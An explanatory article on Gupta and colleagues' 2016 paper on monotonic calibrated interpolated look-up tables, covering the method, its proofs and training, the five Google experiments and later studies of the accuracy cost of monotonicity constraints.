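# "Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables" (Gupta et al., 2016): the method, its evidence and its reception

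## The problem the paper addressed and the look-up tables it started from

*Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (2016), by Gupta, Cotter and colleagues, describes machine-learning models that are flexible enough to fit complicated data but whose predictions never move in the wrong direction when inputs chosen by the user change. Its opening example is a model that estimates the value of a used car. One input, or feature, is the number of kilometres driven. If everything else about the car stays the same, the estimate should never rise as that number rises. A flexible model fitted to a few noisy sales records may break this rule. For example, if three cars with about 120,000 km happened to sell for high prices to eager buyers, the model could learn a bump in the price curve at that point and estimate a higher value for a car with 120,000 km than for the same car with 100,000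 km.

All eight authors worked at Google. They posted a preprint in May 2015, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the final version in July 2016. Maya Gupta, the first author, joined Google from the University of Washington in 2012 and ran the company's GlassBox team, which designs controllable machine learning, according to her biography at the Sloan Film Summit.

Errors of this kind can stay hidden for a long time because they tend to occur where data are sparse. *TensorFlow Lattice* (Gupta, Pfeifer and You, 2017) gives the example of a system that recommends coffee shops. A flexible model fits training data from Tokyo, where there is nearly always a café nearby, but scores a café 10 km away above an identical one 5 km away. Few users in Tokyo would notice. In Texas, where businesses are far apart, the model would send people to the wrong café, and measuring its accuracy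 on more Tokyo data would have done little to reveal the error.

### What "monotonic" means

Write x for the full list of a case's feature values, x[d] for the value of feature d, and f(x) for the model's output. The function f is monotonically increasing in feature d if

f(x) ≥ f(z) for any two inputs x and z with x[d] ≥ z[d] and x[m] = z[m] for every other feature m.

For a decreasing relationship, such as price against kilometres, the first inequality turns round.

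The rule applies only to pairs of cars that are identical except for their odometer readings. A three-year-old car with 90,000 km may well cost more than a fifteen-year-old one with 60,000 km, and a monotonic model can predict this because the cars also differ in age. The rule must hold for every such pair, including combinations of features that nobody has recorded, so checking the training data cannot establish that a model is monotonic. Because the inequality is not strict, the output may stay flat over some range.

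Real data often violate the rule. In *Monotonic classification*, an overview of the field, Cano, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2018) describe a student whose 22 course marks are all equal to or below a classmate's, but whose final grade is higher. No monotonic model can reproduce both grades. Anyone who imposes the constraint assumes that the rule is right and the labels are noisy. If that assumption is wrong, the constraint will reduce accuracy.

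### Earlier methods, and how small their tests were

A linear model is monotonic if its coefficients have the right sign, but it is too inflexible for many problems. For example, two clues, a and b, each between 0 and 1, might indicate whether two records describe the same shop. Either clue alone is nearly conclusive, so the score should be 0 with neither, 0.8 with one and 1 with both. No linear function fits those scores. The polynomial 0.8a + 0.8b − 0.6ab does, and it increases in both clues over the whole range. But one of its coefficients is negative, so the obvious method of allowing only positive coefficients would exclude it. The alternative is to check directly that a polynomial's slope is positive everywhere, which Gupta and colleagues note can be computationally hard.

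Gupta et al. sorted earlier work into four strategies. One is to restrict a flexible class of functions to its monotonic members, for instance by requiring every weight in a neural network to be positive. This guarantees monotonicity, but it can also exclude some monotonic functions. Daniels and Velikova showed in 2010 that such a network needs as many hidden layers as there are features to approximate every monotonic function. They also gave a simple two-feature function that one hidden layer cannot fit. Sill had already proposed a more flexible design in 1998, a network that takes the maximum over each group of positively weighted sums and then the minimum of those maxima. He tested it on at most 10 features and 196 examples.

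Other researchers trained an ordinary model and then repaired it to make it monotonic. A decision tree sends each input through a series of yes-or-no questions to a "leaf" that holds the prediction. To repair a tree, they compared all pairs of leaves and pruned branches until no pair conflicted. In 2002, Potharst and Feelders also tried a cruder method, which was to grow many trees on random subsets of the data and keep one that happened to be monotonic.

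A third group added a penalty to the training objective. The penalty grows when the model's output falls between two sampled inputs when it should rise, or when its slope has the wrong sign at a sampled point. This works with almost any model but generally doesn't guarantee monotonicity, since violations can still occur between the sampled points.

The last strategy changes the training data. Isotonic regression replaces the labels with nearby values that obey the rule, and a simple surface through the new values serves as the model. With several features, the computation generally grows with the fourth power of the number of examples, so ten times the data takes about 10,000 times the computation. The time to predict each new case also grows with the size of the training set.

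Researchers still divide the field in much this way. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) distinguishes soft penalties from constraints built into a network's architecture, and treats Gupta and colleagues' look-up tables as a separate approach that constrains the table's entries with linear inequalities.

The authors' case that earlier work had not scaled rests on a table of 19 methods, with the largest number of features and the largest number of training examples that each publication had used. The figures are strikingly small:

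- No method had gone beyond 12 features, and the one that reached 12 (a nearest-neighbour method with relabelled data) did not guarantee monotonicity. Among those listed with a guarantee, the maximum was 11.
- Half of the 18 methods with any experiments had never used more than 200 examples.
- Only one had used more than 3,434. That was a 2003 study of isotonic regression, with 100,000 examples and two features.

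The two maxima for a method often come from different experiments, so even these figures make the earlier work look slightly better than it was. At least one entry in the table is also doubtful. The table lists Ben-David's 1995 decision tree as guaranteed monotonic, but Cano and colleagues list it as not guaranteed. Their classification fits better with Gupta and colleagues' own text, which describes the method as using a penalty to discourage bad splits.

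A more serious gap is that the table covers publications but not software. Cano and colleagues point to two packages for the statistical language R, GBM and Arborist, that offered monotonic ensembles of trees although the research literature had ignored them. According to RDocumentation, GBM users enter +1, −1 or 0 for each feature to request an increasing, decreasing or arbitrary relationship. Both packages forbid any split that violates the requested direction. This may not guarantee monotonicity, because a rule applied one split at a time does not compare leaves on different branches. The table is therefore good evidence that nobody had published a large test of a flexible, guaranteed monotonic model, but weaker evidence that practitioners had no monotonic models to use.

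### From a sine table to lattice regression

Gupta and colleagues restricted a flexible class of functions, interpolated look-up tables, which are far older than machine learning. Such a table stores a function's values at selected inputs, and interpolation estimates the values between them. For example, a printed sine table lists the sine of 30° as 0.5000 and of 31° as 0.5150. To find the sine of 30.4°, a reader goes four tenths of the way from the first value to the second and gets 0.5060, which is correct to four decimal places.

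The same idea works with several inputs. The entries then sit at the points, or vertices, of a regular grid called a lattice. Printers use such tables, with three or four inputs, to convert colours, because they may have to convert millions of pixels in near real time. Looking up a few neighbouring entries and averaging them takes little computation, and the amount does not depend on how many measurements were used to build the table.

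For a long time, engineers filled these tables by fitting a function to their measurements and then evaluating it at the grid points. Garcia and Gupta (2009) objected in *Lattice Regression* that this procedure optimizes the fitted function, whereas the device uses values interpolated from the table. The fit therefore ignores the table's errors between grid points.

For example, a table for the curve y = x² between 0 and 1 might have entries only at the two ends. If the entries are the curve's own values, 0 and 1, interpolation gives the straight line y = x, which lies above the curve everywhere in between. The entries that minimize the squared error after interpolation are −1/6 and 5/6. Neither equals x² at the ends, but they reduce the mean squared error over the whole range from 1/30 to 1/180.

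Lattice regression does this for the whole table at once. It chooses the entries that minimize the error of the interpolated predictions on the training data, plus a regularizer that penalizes large differences between neighbouring entries. Without this penalty, nothing would determine the entries that have no training data nearby.

Garcia and Gupta tested the method on two printers, using 918 printed colour patches for training and another 918 for testing. They compared it with a table filled in the old way from Gaussian process regression, a standard technique for fitting smooth functions. On an inkjet printer, the best variant of lattice regression cut the mean colour error by 25%, from 2.76 to 2.07. On a laser printer, the mean error fell less, from 4.54 to 4.08, and the worst single error rose from 15.95 to 17.45. Garcia and Gupta acknowledged that their test points lay mainly inside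 the region that the training data covered. They had not tested whether the method behaves well outside that region, which is the situation of the café model in Texas.

In symbols, the interpolated table is

f(x) = θᵀφ(x).

Here θ is the list of table entries and φ(x) is a list of weights, one per entry. The formula multiplies each entry by its weight and adds the results. Gupta and colleagues call f the lattice function. In a table with several cells, only the corners of the cell containing x get a weight above zero.

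The weights usually come from multilinear interpolation, which scales each feature to run from 0 to 1 within the cell, so that every corner is a string of zeros and ones. A corner's weight is the product of one factor per feature: x[d] if the corner has a 1 in position d, and 1 − x[d] if it has a 0. The weights sum to one, and a corner's weight grows as x moves towards it.

Gupta and colleagues illustrate their tables with the problem of deciding whether two listings describe the same business. Suppose the only features are the similarity of the titles and the similarity of the street names, and the table has four entries, with values invented for this example. One pair of listings has a title similarity of 0.8 and a street similarity of 0.5.

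| Corner (title, street) | Entry | Weight | Entry × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.20 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.03 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Output | | | 0.63 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the model would call the pair a match. The entries can be interpreted directly. A perfect title match adds 0.5 to the score when the streets have nothing in common and 0.7 when they are identical, an interaction that a linear model cannot express. The entries also rise along every edge of the square, which is all that monotonicity requires.

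The weakness of look-up tables is that they grow exponentially with the number of inputs. A colour table with 17 grid points for each of three inputs has 4,913 entries, but the same resolution with 12 inputs would need about 580 trillion. Earlier work on lattice regression therefore used only two to four features. Gupta and colleagues used 5 to 16. They did this mostly by using only two grid points per feature, which reduces a 12-feature table to 4,096 entries, and by transforming each feature with a learned one-dimensional function, called a calibrator, before it enters the table. Each additional feature still doubles the number of entries, and they put the practical limit at not much more than 20 features.

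They made five claims for the resulting models:

- The output is monotonic in every feature the user selects, for all possible inputs and not just for those in the training data.
- Accuracy is similar to that of a random forest, an average of many decision trees with no monotonicity constraint, provided the relationships really are monotonic.
- Evaluation is fast. With a cheaper form of interpolation, a table over 20 features takes about 2 microseconds per prediction on a standard processor.
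- Training works at scale, with up to 16 features and hundreds of millions of examples.
- Users get greater transparency, because each entry in the table is simply the model's output for one particular input, and because they know in advance which way the model will respond.

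## How the model guarantees monotonicity and is trained

In the business-matching table, the entries rise along every edge of the square. Gupta and colleagues prove (Lemma 1) that this condition is necessary and sufficient for monotonicity, whatever the number of features. The lemma covers tables with two grid points per feature and multilinear interpolation, which averages all the corners. The output rises in feature d at every point if and only if each corner with a 1 in position d has a larger entry than the corner with a 0 there and the same digits everywhere else.

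One half of the proof relies on the output at the corners. All the weight at a corner falls on that corner's entry, so the output there equals the entry. If the entry is no larger than a neighbouring corner's, the output does not rise from the neighbour to that corner.

For the other half, pair up the corners that differ only in feature d. The weights of the two corners in a pair share every factor except the one for feature d. Call the shared part α, and the two entries θ and θ′. The pair then contributes α[θ(1 − x[d]) + θ′x[d]] to the output, which changes at the rate α(θ′ − θ) as x[d] increases. Adding up the pairs gives

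slope of f in feature d = Σ α(θ′ − θ).

Because the α's are never negative and sum to one, the slope at any point is a weighted average of the differences along the table's edges. If all those differences are positive, the slope is positive too.

In the two-feature table, an identical street name adds 0.3 to the score when the titles have nothing in common and 0.5 when they are identical. If t is the title similarity, the slope in street similarity is 0.3(1 − t) + 0.5t, or 0.3 + 0.2t, which is always positive. If the entry at (1, 1) were 0.4 instead of 1, an identical street name would lower the score by 0.1 when the titles are identical, and the slope would be 0.3 − 0.4t. The score would then fall as the street names became more alike, but only when t exceeded 0.75. Test data with few near-identical titles might not reveal this fault, but comparing 0.4 with the neighbouring entry of 0.5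 would.

The "only if" part of the lemma means that the constraints exclude no monotonic function the table could represent. For example, the polynomial 0.8a + 0.8b − 0.6ab is the same function as a table with entries 0, 0.8, 0.8 and 1. A ban on negative coefficients would rule it out, but the table's entries rise along every edge, so it satisfies the constraints. For a yes-or-no classifier, the condition is still stricter than necessary, since only the decision has to be monotonic, not the score behind it. Gupta and colleagues left open how to constrain the decision alone.

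The 2^D corners form 2^(D−1) pairs along each feature, so constraining all D features takes D·2^(D−1) inequalities, which is 4 for two features and 24,576 for twelve. Finer grids need more, because there is one inequality for every pair of neighbouring grid points. With three grid points for each of twelve features, the count is about 4.25 million.

Training adds these inequalities to the lattice regression objective:

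minimize Σ ℓ(yᵢ, θᵀφ(xᵢ)) + R(θ) over θ, subject to Aθ ≤ 0.

The first term is the error on the training examples, measured by a loss function ℓ such as squared error, and R is the regularizer. Each row of A contains a single 1 and a single −1, so it requires one entry to be no larger than its neighbour. For a decreasing feature the signs swap, and an unconstrained feature has no rows. Other linear constraints can be added in the same way. For example, limiting every entry to between 0 and 1 keeps every prediction in that range, since predictions are averages of entries. To learn a ranking, the user replaces single examples with pairs and penalizes the model when the preferred item does not score sufficiently higher than the other.

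With a convex loss and regularizer, this problem is convex: it has no local minimum that is worse than the best solution.

### A faster interpolation

Multilinear interpolation uses every corner of a cell, so each prediction with 20 features needs 1,048,576 table entries. Gupta and colleagues therefore also used simplex interpolation, a method from colour printing that needs only D + 1 corners for D features and finds them by sorting the input's coordinates within the cell.

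The pair of listings from the earlier example has a title similarity of 0.8 and a street similarity of 0.5. The calculation starts at the corner (0, 0) and switches the features to 1 in order of size, largest first. Switching title leads to (1, 0), and then switching street leads to (1, 1), so the corner (0, 1) is not used. The weights on the three corners, in that order, are the gaps between successive values in the sequence 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0, which are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The output is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, compared with 0.63 from multilinear interpolation.

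The method cuts the square along its diagonal into two triangles, and the function is a flat plane over each. With D features there are D! such pieces. The corners of each piece form a path from the all-zeros corner to the all-ones corner, and each feature switches from 0 to 1 exactly once along it. The slope in a feature is therefore the entry after its switch minus the entry before. If every entry is at least as large as its lower neighbour, no piece slopes downward. The pieces also meet without jumps, so the whole function is monotonic under the same inequalities as before.

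With simplex interpolation, however, a table that violates the monotonicity constraints can give the function a negative slope over a larger area. With 0.4 at (1, 1), the slope in street similarity is −0.1 wherever title similarity is greater than street similarity, which is half of the square. With multilinear interpolation, the slope is negative in a quarter of the square.

Simplex interpolation is faster, but its result depends on how the user defines the features. If the second feature were street *difference*, 0 would mean identical names. With the table relabelled to match, multilinear interpolation would still give 0.63, but simplex interpolation would cut the square along the other diagonal and give 0.61 instead of 0.65. The choice of diagonal also affects which shapes the model can fit, because a classifier's boundary can bend where it crosses the diagonal but must be straight within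 each triangle.

To deal with this, Gupta and colleagues recommend defining every feature so that the output increases with it. For example, a car's kilometres would be entered with the sign reversed. The all-zeros corner is then the most typical negative case and the all-ones corner is the most typical positive one, so the boundary between the classes should cut across the diagonal between them. They were surprised to find that, with this alignment, simplex interpolation was consistently about as accurate as multilinear interpolation.

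Gupta and colleagues timed multilinear and simplex interpolation on one thread of a 3.5 GHz Intel processor. Simplex interpolation was three times faster at 6 features and about 100 times faster at 13. At 20 features it took 750 nanoseconds, while multilinear interpolation took about 12 milliseconds. The paper's introduction instead gives 2 microseconds for simplex interpolation with 20 features and doesn't explain the difference, but even that is 6,000 times faster than multilinear interpolation. Later work reduced evaluation times further. *MLIR* (2020), which presents a toolkit for building compilers, describes a dedicated lattice compiler that made one production model up to 8 times faster. Zhang, Canini and colleagues, in *Fast Linear Interpolation*, report speedups of 5 to 10 times for models with several layers of tables.

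### Calibrators

With two grid points per feature and multilinear interpolation, the output is linear in each feature when the others are fixed. Many real effects are curved. For example, the first 50,000 km may reduce a car's price far more than the next 50,000. Extra grid points would allow a bend, but they multiply the size of the table. With twelve features, using three grid points per feature instead of two increases the number of entries from 4,096 to 531,441.

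A calibrator transforms a feature before it enters the table. For a continuous feature, it is a piecewise linear curve whose segments meet at points called knots. Gupta and colleagues place the knots at evenly spaced quantiles of the training data, so that each segment covers about the same number of examples. They also fix the two ends of the curve to the ends of the grid. Training learns only the curve's values at the knots in between, so five knots for each of twelve features add only 36 parameters. In the business-matching model, the learned calibrator for distance in metres resembled a logarithm, and the one for address similarity was S-shaped.

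Using only two grid points per feature with multilinear interpolation assumes that the other features can stretch, shift or flip a feature's curve, but not give it a different shape. For example, one calibrator could not express an effect of distance that was logarithmic for cafés and linear for garages. Gupta and colleagues initially expected to need much finer grids, but found that two points per feature were enough for most of their problems.

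The guarantee must cover both the calibrators and the table. The output's slope in a raw feature is the table's slope multiplied by the calibrator's, so a dip in the calibrator becomes a dip in the prediction even if the table is monotonic. Training therefore imposes a second set of inequalities that keeps each knot at least as high as the one before it. Narayan and Zhao (2020), in *Adding common sense to machine learning with TensorFlow Lattice*, give this simple constraint as a reason for choosing piecewise linear curves, since polynomials have no comparably simple one. They add that the constraint makes extra knots fairly safe, because a curve that cannot fall has fewer ways to fit noise.

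Gupta and colleagues keep the calibrators of all continuous features increasing, even those the user leaves unconstrained. With two grid points and multilinear interpolation, increasing an unconstrained feature can raise the output in some cases and lower it in others, but the output cannot peak in the middle of the feature's range without a third grid point.

For a categorical feature, the calibrator assigns each category a learned number. In one example, the country feature has three grid points, and the calibrator maps the United States to 0, Great Britain to 0.3, Germany to 1, Argentina to 1.5 and Canada to 2. The table then acts as three classifiers, one for each grid point, and a listing from Argentina uses an equal mixture of the second and third. If the user knows that some categories should rank above others, additional inequality constraints can enforce that order.

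The calibrator can also handle missing values, by learning one number to stand in for them. Giving missing values their own grid points is more flexible. Suppose that, in the two-feature table, the entries for a missing street name are 0.1 for unrelated titles and 0.55 for identical ones. A pair with a title similarity of 0.8 then scores 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.46. A stand-in value of one third would also give 0.1 for unrelated titles, but the entry for identical titles would have to be 0.67, which would raise the score to 0.55, above the matching threshold. With separate grid points, a matching title can add less to the score when the street is missing, which may be sensible if incomplete listings tend to be unreliable. Separate grid points also enlarge the table by half for each feature that has them. With either option, the user can require that a missing value never scores below the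 feature's minimum or above its maximum.

### Penalizing twists

The earlier regularizer for lattice regression pulls the function towards a constant. Gupta and colleagues proposed one that pulls it towards a linear function. In the two-feature table, a perfect title match adds 0.2 more when the streets are identical than when they have nothing in common. This gap measures how much the surface twists, and the penalty, which they call torsion, is proportional to the square of the gap, 0.04. Lowering the entry at (1, 1) from 1 to 0.8 would leave the linear model 0.5t + 0.3s, where s is the street similarity, and reduce the torsion penalty to zero. The older regularizer would still penalize that model's slopes.

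With more features, the penalty adds up these squares over every pair of features and every setting of the other features. According to the documentation for TensorFlow Lattice, a software library for these models, this pushes towards "independence between the contributions of the features". The model can still learn interactions from the data if the penalty is light, but a heavy penalty reduces it to a sum of its calibrated features.

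### Training

Learning the calibrators together with the table makes the problem non-convex, so training may settle on a solution that is not the best one. Finding the best table for fixed calibrators is still a convex problem. Gupta and colleagues started each run with a linear table that obeyed the constraints and with straight-line calibrators, instead of taking the usual precaution of trying several random starting points. They tuned separate step sizes for the two sets of parameters, and in some cases the accuracy depended substantially on the initial step size. Any parameters that satisfy the inequalities give a monotonic model, so the monotonicity guarantee holds even if training does not find the best solution.

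Gupta et al. trained the model with stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly picks a training example at random and moves the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces its error. A step may break some of the inequalities that guarantee monotonicity. The standard remedy is to project after every step, which means moving to the nearest set of parameters that satisfies them all. Cotter, Gupta and Pfeifer (2015), in *A Light Touch for Heavily Constrained SGD*, tried this with a general-purpose solver on a 12-feature table, and one projection took nearly four minutes. Their experiments ran for millions of steps, and at that rate one million steps would have taken about seven years.

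Gupta and colleagues used an approximate projection that always keeps the parameters within the permitted region. The parameters move along the intended step until two neighbouring entries become equal, and those two then move together. Suppose the entry at (1, 0) is 0.5, the entry at (1, 1) is 0.55, and the step would lower the second by 0.2. The second entry falls by 0.05 to meet the first, and the remaining 0.15 is split between them, so each falls by 0.075 to 0.425. This result is the exact projection, but other results can differ from it because the method never separates tied entries within a step, and the parameters can get stuck in a corner of the region with part of the step unused. Later random steps usually free them. Gupta and colleagues found that the final error and test accuracy were statistically similar to those from more exact methods, and they used the approximation for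 all their reported results.

Cotter and colleagues compared the approximate projection with two methods that add a penalty for violated constraints to the objective and project exactly only once, at the end. One of them, LightTouch, checks a small sample of constraints at each step and learns which ones are most likely to matter. On 612,587 training pairs from YouTube, both methods converged significantly faster in running time than the approximate projection. But their intermediate models may violate the constraints, so the guarantee depends on the final projection. TensorFlow Lattice returned to projecting after each step. Narayan and Zhao describe Dykstra's algorithm, which handles groups of constraints in turn, and the TensorFlow documentation also lists a final adjustment that makes the table satisfy the constraints strictly.

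The regularizer was another bottleneck, because torsion on a 12-feature table has 67,584 terms. Gupta and colleagues computed a random sample of the terms at each step and scaled up the result. In one application, sampling 1,024 terms made training 150 times faster, with no statistically detectable change in test accuracy.

Gupta and colleagues found averaging several examples per step particularly effective, because averaged steps break fewer constraints. But with the same approximate projection, Cotter and colleagues found that single examples worked best, because an averaged step changes more entries and so takes longer to check.

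For very large datasets, Gupta et al. divided the examples among many machines, trained a table on each, averaged the tables entry by entry, and sent the average back for further training. Averaging preserves monotonicity because if an entry is no larger than its neighbour in every table, its average is no larger than its neighbour's average. The calibrators have to stay fixed during this stage, since entries from differently calibrated tables refer to different inputs. One machine typically took about 15 minutes for a pass through 4 million examples with a fully constrained 12-feature table, and a hundred machines took about 20 minutes for 400 million.

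These measures don't make the table smaller. With 20 features, simplex interpolation reads only 21 entries per prediction, but the computer still has to store all 1,048,576, and making every feature monotonic takes about 10.5 million inequalities. Gupta and colleagues considered a few million parameters workable on a single machine, so they set the limit at about 20 features. Later models avoid this limit by averaging many small tables or by stacking them in layers, as You, Ding and colleagues did in *Deep Lattice Networks and Partial Monotonic Functions* (2017).

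## Accuracy on five Google problems, and what the constraints cost

Gupta and colleagues tested their tables on five problems from Google. On four, they compared the table's accuracy with that of a linear model and a random forest. The forest had no constraints, and they chose it because random forests do consistently well on benchmark datasets. On the fifth, ranking videos for YouTube, they compared tables trained with and without the constraints.

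| Problem | Training examples | Features (constrained) | Linear model | Random forest | Lattice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business matching | 8,000 | 9 (7) | 66.6% | 81.2% | 81.9% |
| Ad–query scoring | 235,996 | 5 (5) | 77.2% | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| Rendering classifier | 20,000 | 16 (15) | 54.6% | 61.3% | 63.0% |
| Fusing pipelines | 1.6 million | 12 (0) | +8.5% | +9.3% | +9.7% |
| Video ranking | 400 million | 12 (12) | not reported | not reported | see below |

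The figures for fusing pipelines are gains in accuracy over the weaker of two existing systems.

### Business matching

For the business-matching model, expert raters labelled 8,000 pairs of listings for training and 4,000 for testing. Most of the pairs were deliberately hard. The score had to rise with seven measures of similarity, such as title similarity. Two other features, including geographic region, were unconstrained.

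The linear model did badly because the features interact. Two pizza places may share an address because one closed and the other opened there, so a matching location means little if the titles differ. A matching title isn't enough either, since two Starbucks cafés can face each other across a London street.

Gupta and colleagues then changed one part of their model at a time. Accuracy fell from 81.9% to 81.4% without the monotonicity constraints and to 81.1% without calibrators. It fell to 80.7% when they replaced missing values with a learned value instead of giving them their own grid points. All three drops were statistically significant. But with only 3,000 training pairs, the learned value worked better, presumably because there was too little data to learn the extra table entries.

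The constraints slightly improved accuracy here, and Gupta and colleagues infer that the constraints kept the table from fitting noise in a small dataset. But half a percentage point on 4,000 test pairs is about 20 pairs. Their significance test counts only the pairs that two models classify differently, so a net difference of 20 is significant only if there were roughly 100 such pairs or fewer. The test also doesn't account for variation in the training data, and another training sample might have given a different gap.

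The comparison also favoured the constrained table. Gupta and colleagues chose the model's settings, including the strength of the regularizer, with the constraints in place, and kept those settings when they removed the constraints. An unconstrained table might have needed a stronger regularizer, which might have removed some of the half-point difference.

### Ad–query scoring and the rendering classifier

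In the second study, the model scored how well an advertisement matched a web search. It used five measures of a good match, and the score was constrained to be monotonic in all five. The table came within 0.1 points of the forest, and the difference was not statistically significant. Even the linear model was only 1.5 points behind, so a flexible model could improve accuracy much less than in business matching.

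This study is the best evidence for calibrators. With them, the model needed only two grid points per feature and had 57 parameters (32 table entries and 25 values on the calibration curves, including the fixed ends). Without them, cross-validation chose four grid points per feature, which takes 1,024 table entries, and accuracy was 78.4%, compared with 78.7% with calibrators. That difference was not significant either, so the calibrators made the model 18 times smaller without measurably reducing accuracy. Gupta and colleagues expected the smaller model to perform better with noisy features and changing data but did not test this.

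Gupta et al. also trained boosted stumps, a sum of many decision trees with one split each. The model's accuracy was 75.4%, below even the linear model's. Its output changed in steps, unlike a calibrated table's, which has no jumps. As a result, many advertisements tied, and in live experiments scores near a step fluctuated when the features were noisy.

The rendering classifier decided whether a web page should show a particular display element. Nearly all its examples were known to be difficult, so every model scored poorly. The table had 65,536 entries, more than three for each of the 20,000 training examples, and making it monotonic in 15 features required 491,520 inequality constraints. Training took about five hours, most of it spent on the constraints.

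The table beat the forest by 1.7 points, a statistically significant difference of about 42 of the 2,500 test examples. The table had no tuning, whereas cross-validation set the forest's parameters. Gupta and colleagues attribute the advantage to the constraints, which is plausible because they used no other regularizer on such a large table. But they did not report an unconstrained table for this problem, so the advantage could also have come from the shape of the function or from the linear starting point.

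### Fusing pipelines

Two existing systems each estimated the probability that a user belonged to each of seven categories, and the table combined their estimates into one prediction. Gupta and colleagues trained on the older 1.6 million examples and tested on the newest 390,000. They describe no other study as using test data newer than its training data. Averaging the two systems' estimates gained 7.4% over the weaker system, while the table gained 9.7%.

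Gupta and colleagues included the study to show that interpolated tables could handle a large classification problem with several classes, since earlier work had used them only for regression. The study used neither constraints nor calibrators, so it provides evidence about the tables themselves but doesn't show how monotonicity constraints affect accuracy.

### Ranking videos on YouTube

The largest study trained a model to choose what a YouTube user might watch next. Each of its twelve features described a pair of videos, the one just watched and a candidate. One feature was how often people had watched both in the same session. The score had to rise with all twelve. Gupta and colleagues used three grid points per feature, which gave 531,441 table entries. They used simplex interpolation for speed, because YouTube has billions of videos and must keep rescoring them.

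The models learned from clicks. If a user passed over a suggestion and clicked the one below it, the clicked video counted as preferred to the one directly above. Users tend to trust the order of a list and click near the top, so a click further down is better evidence of a real preference. In preliminary trials, models trained only on such pairs were up to 1% more accurate on them than models trained on pairs formed in other ways.

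These pairs made up half of the data. In the other half, the clicked video counted as preferred to one that the existing system had ranked ten places lower. Gupta and colleagues added these pairs to discourage changes to the ranking that did not improve accuracy. On half of the test pairs, a model was therefore counted as correct when it agreed with the existing system.

On the 25 million test pairs, the unconstrained table put the preferred video first about 0.5% more often than the constrained one. But in live experiments, where the models had to rank all videos, those with monotonicity constraints did better on measures of user engagement.

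Gupta and colleagues attribute the reversal to how clicks sample the videos. Users can click only on videos that the existing system has ranked highly, so the click data are dense in one part of the feature space and sparse elsewhere. An unconstrained table can fit the dense part better by taking unreasonable values in the sparse part. The test clicks also come from the dense part, so those values hardly reduce the table's test accuracy.

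An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a table has one feature, with grid points at 0 and 1, and that all the clicks come from videos between 0.8 and 1. Within that range, the best-fitting line happens to fall slightly, from 0.7 to 0.6. To match that line, the table needs an entry of 1.1 at 0, so the videos that are worst on this feature get the highest scores. A monotonic table would instead be flat at about 0.65, which fits the clicks a little less well but doesn't score the worst videos above the rest.

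Another of their findings fits this account. Accuracy on the click data was already very good with 500,000 training pairs, fewer than the number of table entries, and rose only slightly between 10 million and 400 million pairs. Gupta and colleagues explain that the clicks cluster so densely that only a small fraction of the entries affects scores in those regions. If so, the click data would provide little information about most of the table.

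The live result is still hard to assess because Gupta and colleagues give no figures for the size of the improvement, the number of users, the duration or the margin of error, and they do not name the measures of engagement. Cotter and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2016 paper, state that the constraints gave a better model in practice on a YouTube ranking problem, but they give no figures either.

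There are other possible explanations. Gupta and colleagues note that a constraint can serve a second goal, such as favouring fresh videos, which users want in the long run even if they tend to click on familiar ones. If freshness was among the twelve features, constraining it could have lowered click accuracy and raised engagement even if the data were not sparse. Training also differed, since constrained models went through the data ten times, in batches of 32 examples, and unconstrained models went through it once. When Gupta and colleagues averaged tables from 100 machines, the constrained version needed more data to match training on a single machine, so part of a measured gap can come from the training method.

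A public simulation of the same kind of bias, in TensorFlow's tutorial on shape constraints, gave a mixed result. The training data consist mostly of visits to good, popular restaurants, while the test data cover all restaurants more evenly. AUC here is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen restaurant listing that was clicked above one that wasn't, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unconstrained boosted trees scored 0.836 on the test data, although their predicted click rate fell in places as a restaurant's rating rose. Monotonicity alone did not overcome the biased sample, as a lattice that was monotonic in the rating and the number of reviews scored only 0.798. Adding further constraints, such as diminishing returns from extra reviews, raised the score to between 0.846 and 0.859. The tutorial used 162 training examples and one run, so much of the difference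 between these scores may be due to chance.

### Limits of the experimental design

Only two of the five studies, business matching and video ranking, compare the same kind of table with and without monotonicity constraints. Comparisons with a random forest change both the type of model and the constraints, so they do not isolate the constraints' effect on accuracy.

Gupta and colleagues report results for the complete method, with learned calibrators and constraints together, only in the first three studies. The largest dataset in those studies had 235,996 examples, although the paper's headline figure is hundreds of millions. The YouTube study does show that they could train a constrained table at that larger scale, which is the harder part computationally. But the model's feature transforms were fixed in advance, so the study did not test the non-convex joint training of table and calibrators.

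All five datasets are private, so nobody outside Google can repeat the experiments or check how well Gupta and colleagues tuned the forests.

The results do not include a comparison with other flexible monotonic methods, such as neural networks, which would help a reader choosing between monotonic models. The only other models in the results that are guaranteed to be monotonic are linear, and they are too rigid to be serious rivals on most of these problems. Gupta and colleagues give two reasons for the omission. They expected any flexible monotonic method with suitable regularization to have similar accuracy, because a sufficiently fine table can represent any bounded function. They also say that linear regression with non-negative coefficients was the only method with a monotonicity guarantee that had been shown to work with so many features and examples.

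The second reason is fair for 400 million examples but weak for 8,000. Other researchers had already trained a monotonic neural network on 3,434 examples, and the business-matching data were little more than twice that size. The GBM package's monotonic trees were also available, though they may not have fully guaranteed monotonicity. An experiment could have tested the expectation of similar accuracy. If the expectation is correct, the case for lattices rests on their speed and transparency, not on accuracy.

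*Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* makes a general version of this criticism. It argues that if a monotonic rival is already available, the useful comparison is between the two monotonic models, because comparing a constrained model with an unconstrained one measures what is lost by guaranteeing monotonicity, and users can get that guarantee from either monotonic model.

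### Later measurements of the cost

Users who must choose between a constrained and an unconstrained model still need to know how much the constraints reduce accuracy, and there is now better public evidence on this. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, compared boosted trees with and without constraints on five public datasets about loan defaults and bankruptcies. He used the libraries XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, and tuned both versions of each model over the same range of settings. He measured the loss as the percentage fall in AUC, so a drop from 0.80 to 0.79 would be a loss of 1.25%.

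He also trained XGBoost models with every constraint reversed, so that, for example, a higher income had to raise the predicted risk of default. The table gives the range across the three libraries for the correct constraints and the XGBoost result for the reversed ones.

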